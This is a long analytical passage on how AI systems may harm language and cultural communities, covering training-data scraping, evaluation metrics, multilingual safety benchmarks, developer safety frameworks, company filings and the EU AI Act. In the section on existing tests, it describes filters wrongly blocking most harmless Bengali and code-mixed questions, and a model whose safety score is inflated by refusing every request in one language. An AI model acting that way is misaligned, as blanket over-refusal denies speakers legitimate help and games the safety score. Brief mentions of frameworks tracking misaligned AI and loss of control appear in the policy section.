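Mihalcea and colleagues note that developers copy most of their training data from the web. If a local radio station posts interviews with elders online, a company can copy them along with millions of other files, train a model and sell a service that speaks the elders' language. Te Taka Keegan describes a real case of this kind, complaining that companies took Māori text and audio without any Māori input.

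The elders may be wronged as individuals, because they agreed only to a radio interview. The community may also lose its shared control over who hears a story that only certain families should tell. It may lose bargaining power too, because a company that has already copied an archive has little reason to pay for it or accept conditions. These harms can occur even if the model's output in the language is fluent and never offensive.

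Outsiders can't easily find out how common this is, because developers disclose little about their training data. Mihalcea and colleagues write of a "crisis in data transparency". They also raise the opposite problem, that collecting data from the web leaves out people with little or no internet access, whom they put at 37% of the world's population. A community can reasonably want its language in the models and still object to how a company obtained it.

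### What communities gain

In June 2024, Google Translate added 110 languages, including Fon, two months after The Atlantic reported that a model had treated Fon as fictional. *Scaling neural machine translation to 200 languages*, published by a team at Meta the same year, reports translation quality 44% higher than that of the best earlier systems on a standard automatic measure. A Fon speaker who doesn't read French can now point a phone at a medicine label or a letter from a school and get some idea of what it says. This makes people who previously had to ask a relative a good deal more independent.

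Models can also help people learn or revive a language. A synthetic voice like the one Keegan and Eng built could let learners hear any sentence in their own dialect, not only those recorded in an archive.

Machine translation can help or harm a small language, depending on who uses it. Wikipedia editors have used Meta's system to translate articles into such languages. A fluent editor who corrects each draft can add to the language's written record much faster than before, but someone who can't read the language and posts the drafts uncorrected adds the system's errors to that record.

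Like much of the evidence for harm, the evidence for these benefits is limited because it comes mostly from tests of what the systems produce. A higher translation score doesn't show that more people are using Fon. Better translation could either increase or reduce use of the small language among its 40,000 speakers. A shopkeeper might put up notices in it again, knowing that any customer can translate them with a phone. Or parents might decide that their children no longer need it, since a phone can translate whatever their grandmother says.

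## How evaluations measure harm to groups

In most evaluations, evaluators collect a model's answers, score each one and combine the results. They can take an overall average, report each group separately, or measure a property that only the whole set of answers has, such as variety. This choice largely determines which harms to groups they can find. Some harms don't show up in a model's answers. For example, a developer can't learn from translation scores whether parents have stopped speaking a small language to their children.

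### Averages and scores for each group

Let s₁ be the share of answers in one language that are safe and w₁ that language's share of all traffic, and so on for each of n languages. The overall average is:

A = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Suppose 1% of a model's traffic is in a small language. The model responds safely to 70% of that traffic and 97% of the rest, so its average safety rate is 0.99 × 97% + 0.01 × 70%, or 96.7%. Speakers of the small language get unsafe answers ten times as often as everyone else, but the average is only 0.3 points lower than if the model had done equally well in that language.

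An average that gives every language the same weight can still hide a low score in one of them. If a model supports 50 languages and scores 97% in 49 of them and 72% in the other, the average is 96.5%.

Disaggregated evaluation reveals the problem because it reports s₁, s₂ and the rest separately. Few people will read 50 figures, so evaluators often add a summary. The worst-group score is the lowest figure, here 70%, and the gap is the highest minus the lowest, here 27 points. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) discusses two further summaries from economics. The Gini coefficient, G, is zero when all scores are equal and rises as they become less equal. Sen welfare multiplies the mean score by (1 − G), so higher scores and more equal scores both raise it. The table compares two invented models that each support two languages.

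| | Scores | Mean | Worst-group score | Gap | Gini | Sen welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 97% and 70% | 83.5% | 70% | 27 points | 0.08 | 76.75% |
| Model B | 40% and 40% | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0 | 40% |

A developer that compared the models only by the gap or the Gini coefficient would choose Model B, which is worse for everybody. Model A's Gini coefficient of 0.08 also looks negligible, although a 27-point gap is large. The worst-group score is easier to understand and leads to the right choice here, but it leaves out every other group.

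Uppadhyay and colleagues tested seven open models in up to 63 languages and found that the average score was 42% in the languages with the least online data and 70% in those with the most. Much the same languages scored near the bottom on every model. Features such as a language's script, family and distance from English accounted for 79% of the variation between languages on tests of understanding and 92% on tests of reasoning. A developer can therefore reasonably guess which languages its model will handle badly, even without a test in those languages. A better model may not close the gap, since Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025), in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, found that models with higher overall scores weren't necessarily fairer across languages.

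Small samples make worst-group scores unreliable. Suppose a model's true safety score is 90% in each of 100 languages, and evaluators ask 50 questions per language. There is about a 60% chance that at least one language will score below 80% by bad luck. Evaluators should retest the lowest-scoring languages with new questions before concluding that the model is less safe in them.

Evaluators also can't test every group. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) points out that the number of groups grows exponentially when evaluators combine characteristics. Combining 100 languages, four age bands and three levels of schooling gives 1,200 groups, and 50 questions for each would mean 60,000 answers to score.

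### Variety across all outputs

Some changes to a model don't affect the score of any individual answer. Suppose parents ask a model for bedtime stories, and it draws equally on ten storytelling traditions. After an update, 91% of the stories come from one tradition and 1% from each of the other nine. Every story is well written and inoffensive, and parents like them as much as before.

To detect this change, evaluators have to examine all the stories together. A common measure is Shannon entropy, which is highest when all categories are equally common and zero when only one is left. If p₁ is the share of stories from one tradition, p₂ the share from another, and so on, the entropy in bits is:

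H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

With ten equal shares, H is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. After the update, the dominant tradition contributes 0.12 bits and the other nine together contribute 0.60, so H falls to 0.72 bits. The effective number of traditions, 2 to the power of H, falls from 10 to about 1.6.

A simple count of traditions would miss the change, because there would still be ten. The combined share of the five most common traditions is more useful, since it rises from 50% to 95%. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) applies measures like these to the names of characters in AI-written stories in four languages. Nothing is wrong with a single story whose heroine has a common name, and the repetition is visible only across many stories.

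| | Average safety or quality | Worst-group score | Entropy of the stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model handles one small language badly | 97% → 96.7% | 97% → 70% | Unchanged |
| Stories converge on one tradition | Unchanged | Unchanged | 3.32 → 0.72 bits |

Disaggregation doesn't help with the stories, because their ratings stay just as high whether evaluators divide them by the reader's language or by the story's tradition. Evaluators could count the stories from each tradition, but that would measure the collection rather than the quality of each story. They can't rate stories that the model didn't write, and Corvi and colleagues note that erasure is especially hard to identify because it often consists of a lack of representation.

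In this example, someone has already sorted the stories into traditions. Without such labels, evaluators have to compare the texts directly. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) lists four common ways to do this: by vocabulary, sentence structure, opinions expressed, or overall meaning. To compare meaning, evaluators usually use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

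The Vendi Score uses these numbers to estimate how many distinct texts a collection contains. Evaluators calculate the similarity of every pair of texts, arrange the results in a matrix and find its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₘ, scaled so that they add up to 1. The score is:

V = exp(−(λ₁ ln λ₁ + λ₂ ln λ₂ + … + λₘ ln λₘ))

Two identical texts have a Vendi Score of 1, and two with nothing in common score 2. Two texts with a similarity of 0.5 score about 1.75. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the Vendi Score agreed with the majority of human judges 87% of the time about the diversity of AI-written proposals, more often than the other measures tested. The score might be much less accurate for folk tales in a language that the embedding model represents poorly. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) warns that the score depends on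 the embedding model, so evaluators should use the same one for every system they compare.

This dependence would let a developer try several measures and publish the most flattering result. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) offers a sensible safeguard, which is to choose a set of measures before looking at the results. Developers also have to decide which tasks call for varied answers, since everyone who asks for the boiling point of water should get the same one. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) observes that earlier studies often applied one notion of diversity to every task.

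Even for stories, ten equal shares aren't obviously the right target, and the entropy would be the same whichever tradition made up the 91%. A fall in entropy is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that any community has lost something, since parents may know plenty of other stories.

### What existing tests cover

*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviews 37 benchmarks, or standard tests, published from 2019 to 2026. Only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks focus on languages with little data, compared with nine of the 10 benchmarks that test general ability.

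They scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on up to nine features. The safety benchmarks scored highest on reporting results by language (1.44 on average) and lowest on dialects and mixed languages (0.44). Their averages were 0.81 for using local categories of harm and 0.78 for involving the community in checking the test. When the second author rescored 12 of the benchmarks, the two authors' scores matched exactly 51% of the time and were within one point of each other 92% of the time, so only the larger differences between averages mean much.

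One case in the review shows how much an average could hide. WildGuard, a filter that flags harmful content, had an F1 score of 78.89% on Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, but only 2.32% on Tamil, which is also widely spoken there. F1 combines the share of flagged text that is harmful with the share of harmful text that the filter flags. WildGuard's own tests were only in English, so the failure isn't surprising, but a Singaporean platform that relied on it would leave Tamil speakers almost unprotected.

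Filters can also fail by blocking harmless text, and only five of the 27 safety benchmarks systematically measure this. One kind of filter blocks statistically unusual text, on the assumption that attacks often look unusual. It blocked 87.1% of harmless questions in Bengali and 97.9% of harmless questions that mixed languages. In the invented safety example, a developer could raise the small language's score from 70% to 100% by having the model refuse every request in that language. A reviewer who saw only the worst-group safety score would mistake this for a large improvement, so developers also need to report wrongful refusals by language.

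In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) extracted 791 measures of AI ethics from 257 computing papers, collected up to February 2024, and asked what kind of harm each measure could signal. They linked 104 of the measures to representational harm, which occurs when a system reinforces the low standing of a social group. One such measure is the proportion of a system's content that features each group.

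They linked another 198 measures to allocative harm, which occurs when a system distributes information, resources or opportunities in a way that disadvantages marginalised groups. For example, evaluators can divide one group's loan approval rate by another's. If a bank's model approves 30% of applicants from a minority and 50% from the majority, the ratio is 0.6, well below the minimum of 0.8 set by a common rule of thumb.

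Another 205 measures concern harm to society as a whole, but all of them deal with either people's understanding of AI systems or environmental damage, and none with cultural harm. One measure of representational harm, called "commonality", comes closer. It estimates whether users of a recommendation system encounter content that gives them a shared cultural experience. So researchers have measured something collective at least once, though this measure covers only the content people encounter, not what happens to their culture.

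Rismani and colleagues distinguish a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm, from the harm people experience. They found no case of researchers tracing a measurement of a model or another single component to a harm users later experienced. None of the papers they reviewed discussed using its measures for long-term monitoring, although a few tracked energy use or emissions over time. Only 27% of the measures came with a criterion for interpreting the result. Without one, a reviewer who learns that story diversity has fallen to 0.72 bits still has to decide whether that is too low for release. Most of the papers predate the wide use of chatbots, so the exact numbers are out of date.

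### Translated questions and cultural trivia

The cheapest way to test a model in a new language is to translate an English test. Only eight of the 37 benchmarks in Mustafa and Wu's review took all their material from native speakers or native-language sources, and most of the others combined such material with translated or machine-written text. When the developers of one Chinese and English benchmark asked ChatGPT to translate unsafe questions, it refused some and altered some of the answers. They switched to another translator but still had to drop a category of sensitive topics because the right answers to political questions differed between the two languages.

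Even a well-translated evaluation may miss the way people talk. On an Indonesian benchmark, models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese and other local varieties. The benchmark also added seven categories of harm that common Western lists lack, including supernatural beliefs and regional separatism. Local categories can raise disputes too, since a minority that wants self-government may not agree that talk of separatism is harmful.

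Tests that native speakers write from scratch avoid some of these problems but make languages harder to compare. In one set of hate speech tests, the best system scored higher in Bodo (0.85), a language of north-east India with little data, than in English (0.81). But the Bodo questions were the easiest on average, so the scores don't show that the system understood Bodo better. Developers need carefully translated questions to compare languages and locally written ones to find harms that nobody thought of in English.

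Tests of cultural knowledge have a different weakness. Many ask for facts about food, festivals or etiquette, usually country by country. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) examined the limitations acknowledged in 57 papers on culture and language technology. These included covering only a few cultures (40% of papers) and treating culture as fixed (12%). Thirty-six percent of the papers used nationality to stand for culture.

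Zhou and colleagues argue that facts collected from online discussions of culture are stereotypes. People in the American Midwest often call a fizzy drink "pop". Saying "pop" is a sign of coming from the Midwest, but the statement "Midwesterners say 'pop'" is folklore that many people know and some Midwesterners don't fit. A model that has learned thousands of such statements may score very well and still treat every user from a place as typical of it. The facts are still useful, because a model that describes Diwali as a dish can't help someone plan a Diwali party. But evaluators also need to test whether a model uses them at the right times. For example, someone may want a model to understand their dialect but not reply in it.

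*A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators check whether a model recognises that a question depends on culture, works out which culture is relevant, and then answers well. If asked whether it is polite to leave food on one's plate, a model should recognise that the answer differs between countries. If asked for a typical Indian breakfast, it should mention both northern parathas and southern idlis. The paper proposes combining factual questions with human ratings of whether an answer is appropriate, and cautions that people may mistake a high score for a guarantee of safety.

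The framework is more demanding than a quiz, but its breakfast test examines one answer at a time. A model could give ten million people the same balanced paragraph about parathas and idlis and pass every time. If many of them then used that paragraph in a school essay or on a menu, Indian writing about breakfast would become more uniform. Evaluators would have to compare the answers to notice the repetition.

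### Building tests with communities

Evaluations need people who can judge whether an answer is appropriate, and qualified judges are scarce. One benchmark's developers paid professionals between $19 and $54 an hour to adapt questions into 28 languages. An African hate speech dataset needed more than 20 institutions, and it still has fewer than 200 examples of hate speech in some of its 15 languages. Contributors who speak the right language may also come mostly from one country. For an Arabic benchmark, 110 native speakers from eight countries wrote the questions, but about two thirds of them came from Egypt. Dev and colleagues warn that if raters come mainly from the dominant culture, a model may score well because it suits that culture.

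Automated judges are much cheaper, since a developer can have one model score another's answers overnight. But the judge may have the same knowledge gaps as the model it scores. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) tried a compromise in which people decide what counts as a good result and a model applies their criteria. They held workshops with 10 blind or partially sighted people in Britain, 9 people from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and 8 from Kerala. Each group discussed pictures of two objects, such as a guide cane or a Kerala racing boat, and said what made a picture acceptable. The researchers turned the points of agreement into a checklist for each object.

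The participants had knowledge that GPT-4o lacked. GPT-4o's own checklist for a braille notetaker, a device for writing and reading braille, required a display for visual feedback. Participants also made choices that no expert could have made for them. Real notetakers can have an ordinary or a braille keyboard, and the blind participants preferred pictures with braille keyboards, partly because these better reflect the culture of touch.

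GPT-4o then applied the communities' checklists to 300 new pictures, 50 of each object. Its verdicts matched those of a human member of the research team for 78% to 88% of the pictures, depending on the object. Most of the pictures were bad, however, and for four of the six objects, a judge that rejected every picture would have matched the human more often than GPT-4o did. The human rejected all 50 pictures of the racing boat, for example, while GPT-4o approved 17% of them. GPT-4o was very good at judging colours and poor at judging shapes, such as the arrangement of dots in a braille cell. It is now an old model, and a newer one might do much better, but developers should check an automated judge separately on good and bad examples before they trust it.

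The checklists also leave out disagreement. Participants disagreed about 33% of the workshop pictures, and the researchers dropped disputed criteria, such as whether a guide cane may have red reflective tape. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that this could reinforce the dominant view within a community. The method gives developers useful, informed opinions about what a good picture looks like, but those opinions don't amount to consent, and eight people from Kerala can't approve a model on behalf of the whole state.

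It would be impossible to hold workshops for every object in every culture. Johnson and colleagues suggest having a model draft the checklist, asking a few community members to correct it, and holding longer discussions where the draft is badly wrong. The draft for a Kerala sari overlapped a good deal with the community's version, so this approach could save work for well-documented objects. It would save the least work for small communities, because models know the least about them.

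### Measuring collective harm directly

All of these tests examine what a model produces. To measure collective harm directly, researchers would have to examine the community. They would first need to agree with its members on what matters. One community may worry most about which language children speak, and another about whether outsiders are performing its ceremonial songs. For the small language, they could use the comparison of two similar communities suggested earlier, with surveys before the release and for years afterwards. If L is the share of parents who speak the language to their toddlers, the simplest estimate of the model's effect is:

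Effect = (L after − L before) where people use the model − (L after − L before) where they don't

In practice, it would usually be a comparison of heavy and light use, because few communities will have no access to any model.

The required sample size is a serious obstacle. To reduce the margin of error from ten percentage points, as in the earlier example, to four, researchers would need to survey about 2,400 parents each time instead of 400. A community with 5,000 children under ten has only about 1,500 aged one to three, so researchers would have to interview almost every family or combine results from several communities.

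Other signs of change are easier to track. Researchers could count new books, radio programmes and public forum messages in the small language, or measure how varied its speakers' writing is. These figures could serve as early warnings, but they can mislead, because people may post less in a language online while speaking it at home as much as ever.

Researchers also need to know how much people use the models. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) distinguish between unfairness in a model's outputs, unfairness in the decisions people make with it, and its cumulative effects on society. They argue that outsiders can study the effects on society only if companies disclose how and where people use their systems. For the small language, the most useful figures would be how many people in the region use each model, in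 which languages and for what. Without these figures, researchers might find that the language had declined faster after a model's release, but they couldn't tell whether it had declined most where people used the model most.

Raman and colleagues recognise that disclosure can itself do harm if it reveals sensitive information. This could easily happen in a small community. If a developer reported that 30 people in one valley had asked a model about a clan's ritual songs, neighbours might guess who those people were. Developers should therefore publish only broad totals and give researchers more detail under terms that the community has accepted.

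## What developers' policies and AI laws say about groups

A developer would have to change or delay a release only if a company policy or a law required it, even if researchers proved that the model was speeding up the decline of a language. Large AI developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which list the dangers that require them to hold back a model until they have reduced the risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't include harm to a culture or a language community in those lists. Some laws come closer to covering such harm, mostly through general phrases about fundamental rights and society.

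### What can hold back a release

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks dangerous capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. If a model reaches the "High" level in one of them, OpenAI won't release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At the "Critical" level, the company requires safeguards even during development. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

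These rules can place a substantial burden on developers. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI was rewriting the framework and had introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%. By September 1, the company had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, its first model to do so, and needed stronger safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

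OpenAI adds a risk to its tracked list only if it meets five criteria, and the decline of a small language would not meet most of them.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Decline of a small language |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the capability to severe harm | There is a path to language loss, but not to harm that OpenAI counts as severe |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for the harm | Researchers have no such test yet |
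| Severe | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Far below this level |
| Net new | The outcome was out of reach with the tools of 2021 | Schools, migration and television ended languages long before chatbots |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly repair it | Slow, but possibly irreversible |

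The severity criterion alone would exclude the loss of a language with 40,000 speakers, because that loss would have to cost each speaker $5 million to do $200 billion of damage.

OpenAI set a lower threshold in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its risks include contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. A shift between languages over thirty years would not meet this threshold because it is not a single incident.

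Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, covers catastrophic risks, which the company describes as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI with access to sensitive assets, and the automation of research in fields such as weapons development and AI. Anthropic also considers other risks important, but addresses them through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

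Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI that greatly accelerates AI research or undermines human control. If a model reaches none of the capability levels Google has defined for these areas, the company deems its risk acceptable. In April 2026 Google added lower levels for harm that is significant but not severe, but only for weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. A model that sped up the loss of a language would pass the framework's tests, and only Google's other responsibility practices could address that harm.

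Of the listed dangers, manipulation is the closest to cultural harm. Google's exploratory level for manipulation describes a model that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI includes manipulation in its governance framework but thinks monitoring after release handles many such risks better than testing beforehand. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved persuasion out of the company's main framework. A large covert campaign to turn a minority against its own language might count as harmful manipulation, but it isn't manipulation when a family switches to the national language because the model is more useful in it.

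OpenAI's description of its safeguards for released models doesn't cover that case either. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, presents them as protection against misuse and misalignment. A pupil who uses a homework helper for homework isn't misusing it, and a model that gives good help is behaving as its developer intends.

The frameworks set out when a developer must hold back a model, but a developer can always be more cautious. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if its policy doesn't require it. So developers can already consider harm to a community when making release decisions, but these frameworks don't commit them to doing so.

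### Rules for how models behave

The rules a developer applies in an alignment review could protect groups even where the release triggers don't. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells its models to apply the same values and judgements to different users and to avoid assumptions based on a person's background or identity. This protects individuals from unfair treatment as members of a group. OpenAI also forbids its models from helping with genocide or persecution. That rule addresses attacks on groups, but it doesn't cover harms such as the decline of a language, which can happen without anyone attacking its speakers.

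Anthropic goes further in its January 2026 constitution, asking Claude to weigh the protection of vulnerable groups, act in ways that people from many traditions could reasonably accept, and be wary of homogenising the world's diversity. Anthropic also notes that because copies of the same model make highly correlated choices, consistent mistakes add up. This is very similar to the worry about ten million people receiving the same paragraph on Indian breakfasts.

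A model can't easily act on this concern because it normally handles one conversation at a time, without information about how many other people have received the same answer. If a student asked for an essay in the national language and Claude insisted on using the smaller language, it would override the student's choice, and the student could use another model.

Reviewers are in a better position because they could measure variety across many answers and treat a sharp fall as a failure to meet Anthropic's own standard. But the constitution doesn't specify how much variety is enough, and Anthropic hasn't made a minimum level a condition of release.

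### What developers publish about groups

Developers could at least use system cards to show outsiders how a model treats different groups, but practice varies a great deal between companies. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* scored 186 reports that developers published with their models, and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders, on seven topics, including stereotypes, unequal performance, privacy and environmental costs. A report got 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the results properly.

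| Average score for reports at release | Bias and stereotypes | Unequal performance | All seven topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Google | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.30 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.74 |

Overall, developers' evaluations averaged 0.77 and outsiders' averaged 2.64. Part of that gap comes from the method. The researchers looked for outside work by searching for each topic, so they were unlikely to pick up a study that ignored it, but they gave a developer's report a zero for every topic it left out. The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, not how good the evaluation was or whether the model treated people fairly.

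The researchers concluded that reporting on bias has declined. Meta, for example, gave detailed results for its early Llama models but only vague mentions for its most recent release in the study. Across all developers, though, the average score for reporting on bias fell from 0.94 in early 2024 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the third, for which the researchers had only 11 models.

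They also interviewed ten people who worked for model developers. One, at a company, said that bias gets reasonable consideration but isn't a priority and, in the current political climate, is "something we downplay". Another complained that there are no evaluations for bias because it depends so heavily on context. Toxic content gets more attention, partly because it can embarrass a company's business customers. Ten people are too few to represent the industry, and few came from outside Europe and North America. Still, they give a plausible reason why a developer might test for insults to a minority but not for the slow loss of its language.

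The newest system cards came out after this study. Anthropic's September 2026 card, which reports results on two multilingual benchmarks, would probably score at least 2 on unequal performance. But a card could get a perfect score without any information about a community, because the researchers left out evaluations of a model's effects on society. They chose topics that developers can usually test without knowing how people will use a model. That was sensible for comparing companies, but it means nobody has done a similar count for collective harm.

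### Which harms reach company filings

Companies listed on American stock exchanges have to tell investors about material risks, including risks from AI. They can be liable for misleading statements, so these filings carry more legal weight than a system card. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested whether the filings cover the harms AI causes. They gathered 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or used the systems involved. A language model sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into 24 types. On a sample of 100 incidents, its labels agreed closely with a human's.

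The researchers had company filings from before and after 1,901 incidents. They called an incident "missed" if the company hadn't disclosed that type of risk in either set of filings. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about the type of risk in the chatbot incident, but it didn't disclose the type behind the harm to the Turkish sites, either before or after it happened.

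Companies had not disclosed the relevant risk beforehand in half of the 1,901 incidents. That share was 41% when the harm fell on individuals or organisations, 53% when it fell on groups of people, and 78% when it fell on society. The kind of harm made an even bigger difference. Companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to social systems, such as damage to the public's sources of information. The number of risks each company disclosed doesn't explain this gap. The researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents and found that companies would have disclosed 29% of the social harms beforehand by chance, compared with the 1% they had actually disclosed.

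However, disclosure can change quickly. Companies missed 85% of incidents involving discrimination or toxic content against groups before 2024, but only 3% after that, while the share of social harms they missed only fell from 99% to 96%. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that people who suffer discrimination can complain, sue or stop using a product, which costs the company money, whereas a harm that affects everybody rarely gives anyone a claim. They saw the filings but not the costs, so they can't rule out that some companies failed to disclose risks that mattered to investors.

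If the explanation is right, companies would have especially little reason to tell investors about the small language's decline, because none of its 40,000 speakers could easily sue over a helpful product that they chose to use. One of the 24 risk types, "economic and cultural devaluation", mentions culture, and companies disclosed it fairly often. But it mainly concerns AI that devalues human work, such as that of illustrators, who can sue.

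The filings in the study are written to inform investors, so a company that left a harm out of them may still have considered it when deciding on a release. The sample excludes companies that were private at the time, including OpenAI and Anthropic. A match is also a low standard, since nearly half of the valid matches checked relied on a general sentence about the company's AI. Only 1% of the incidents led a company to add anything specific to its next filing.

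### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI. One ban, in force since February 2025, covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. It applies only if the system distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or another. The Act's introductory text gives ethnic and religious minorities as examples of people in such a situation. A lender would probably break this rule if it built a chatbot to push ruinous loans on poor members of a minority. The victims would be individuals, singled out because they belong to a group. A neighbouring ban on manipulative techniques also mentions significant harm to a "group of persons", but it too requires that the system distort people's decisions. Neither ban covers a homework helper that merely works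 better in one language than in others.

The Act also requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. This requirement applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. They must identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific risks to them. For example, a city that used AI to allocate school places might have to consider a linguistic minority. The Act's rules on these high-risk uses were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. The duty falls on the organisation using the system, not on the developer of the underlying model, so the assessment comes too late to affect that model's release.

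Developers of general-purpose models have had their own duties since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. Those with the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include large-scale damage to fundamental rights or to society as a whole. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, drew mainly on the Code to write a template for developers' frameworks. In it, METR names four main risks (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation) and has developers look for others.

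This search for other risks is the part of the Act that offers the best chance of covering collective harm. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights commits the Union to respect cultural, religious and linguistic diversity, so a developer would struggle to argue that harm to such diversity is irrelevant to fundamental rights. But that article binds the EU and its member states, not companies, and gives no community a right to a particular outcome. The risk must also be large-scale. A regulator might accept that models are damaging dozens of small European languages at once, but would find it much harder to build a case on one language with 40,000 speakers.

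Raman and colleagues argue that the Act's criteria for high-risk systems emphasise health and safety over inequality, and that the Code prioritises serious incidents over the accumulated effect of biased answers. Their criticism of the Code is fair, but their criticism of the Act is slightly too harsh. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) lists education, employment, border control and the courts among the Act's high-risk uses, where unfair treatment is at least as great a danger as physical injury. The Act does much less for people who are each treated fairly but still lose something they share.

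### International agreements and enforcement

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it must assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must uphold equality and the ban on discrimination. The treaty therefore protects people mainly as individuals and as members of groups. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but each state decides how to deal with other companies. It creates no new court, so people with complaints depend on the remedies available in their own country.

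UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is the only one of these instruments that addresses the small-language case directly. It encourages governments to examine how translation software, voice assistants and similar systems affect human language, and to address the risk that endangered languages and local dialects could disappear as people use them less. UNESCO's member states adopted the text unanimously, but it isn't binding on governments and places no duties on developers.

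| | Whom it protects | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: ban on exploiting vulnerabilities | Individuals, often as members of a group | National authorities, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| AI Act: fundamental rights assessment | Individuals and members of affected groups | National authorities |
| AI Act: duties for the most capable models | Individuals and society as a whole, with possible room for communities | The European Commission |
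| Council of Europe treaty | Individuals, including as members of a group | States that ratify it, through their own courts and regulators |
| UNESCO recommendation | Individuals and communities | Nobody |

### Why the triggers are narrow

Developers give several reasons for limiting what can block a release. OpenAI sets a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic wants to keep its policy focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important. Google wants safeguards to be proportionate to a model's expected impact, "balancing safety with innovation". There is a good case for such limits, because a team with three weeks to find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon shouldn't spend one of those weeks testing how it handles folk tales.

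Anthropic also raises a collective action problem. If a careful developer stopped to add protections while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Since February 2026, the company has therefore separated what it will do by itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. Google may likewise judge that releasing a model adds little risk if another public model has similar capabilities and weaker safeguards. Both companies are thinking of dangers such as weapons, but the reasoning also applies to protecting a small language, because families could switch to a competitor's homework helper. Such competition is a good reason for common rules, but it doesn't justify never assessing the harm.

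Critics such as Fry object to ranking risks so neatly, arguing that nobody can calculate the likelihood and impact of the uncertainties some AI technologies create, and that judgements of risk tend to reflect dominant views about whose interests matter most. The point about uncertainty has merit, since a developer can miss a harm when no test for it exists. But the developers' priorities don't rest only on bias, because a pandemic would also kill members of small communities.

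Raman and colleagues make a more practical proposal, which would require companies to investigate and disclose their models' effects. Developers could do this without adding anything to their list of catastrophic risks. The proposal would not have regulators prescribe what counts as a fair outcome, because a general-purpose model has too many uses for one definition to suit them all.

The narrow triggers in developers' policies matter beyond the companies that wrote them because, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such policies served as a foundation for the EU AI Act and for laws in California and New York. Harms that developers leave out of their policies may therefore be missing from the laws too, and companies are unlikely to evaluate them voluntarily. One company employee interviewed for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* said that evaluations often go ahead only if they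 help to sell the product or affect business results, or "if regulation forces us".

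## Weighing harm to a community in a release decision

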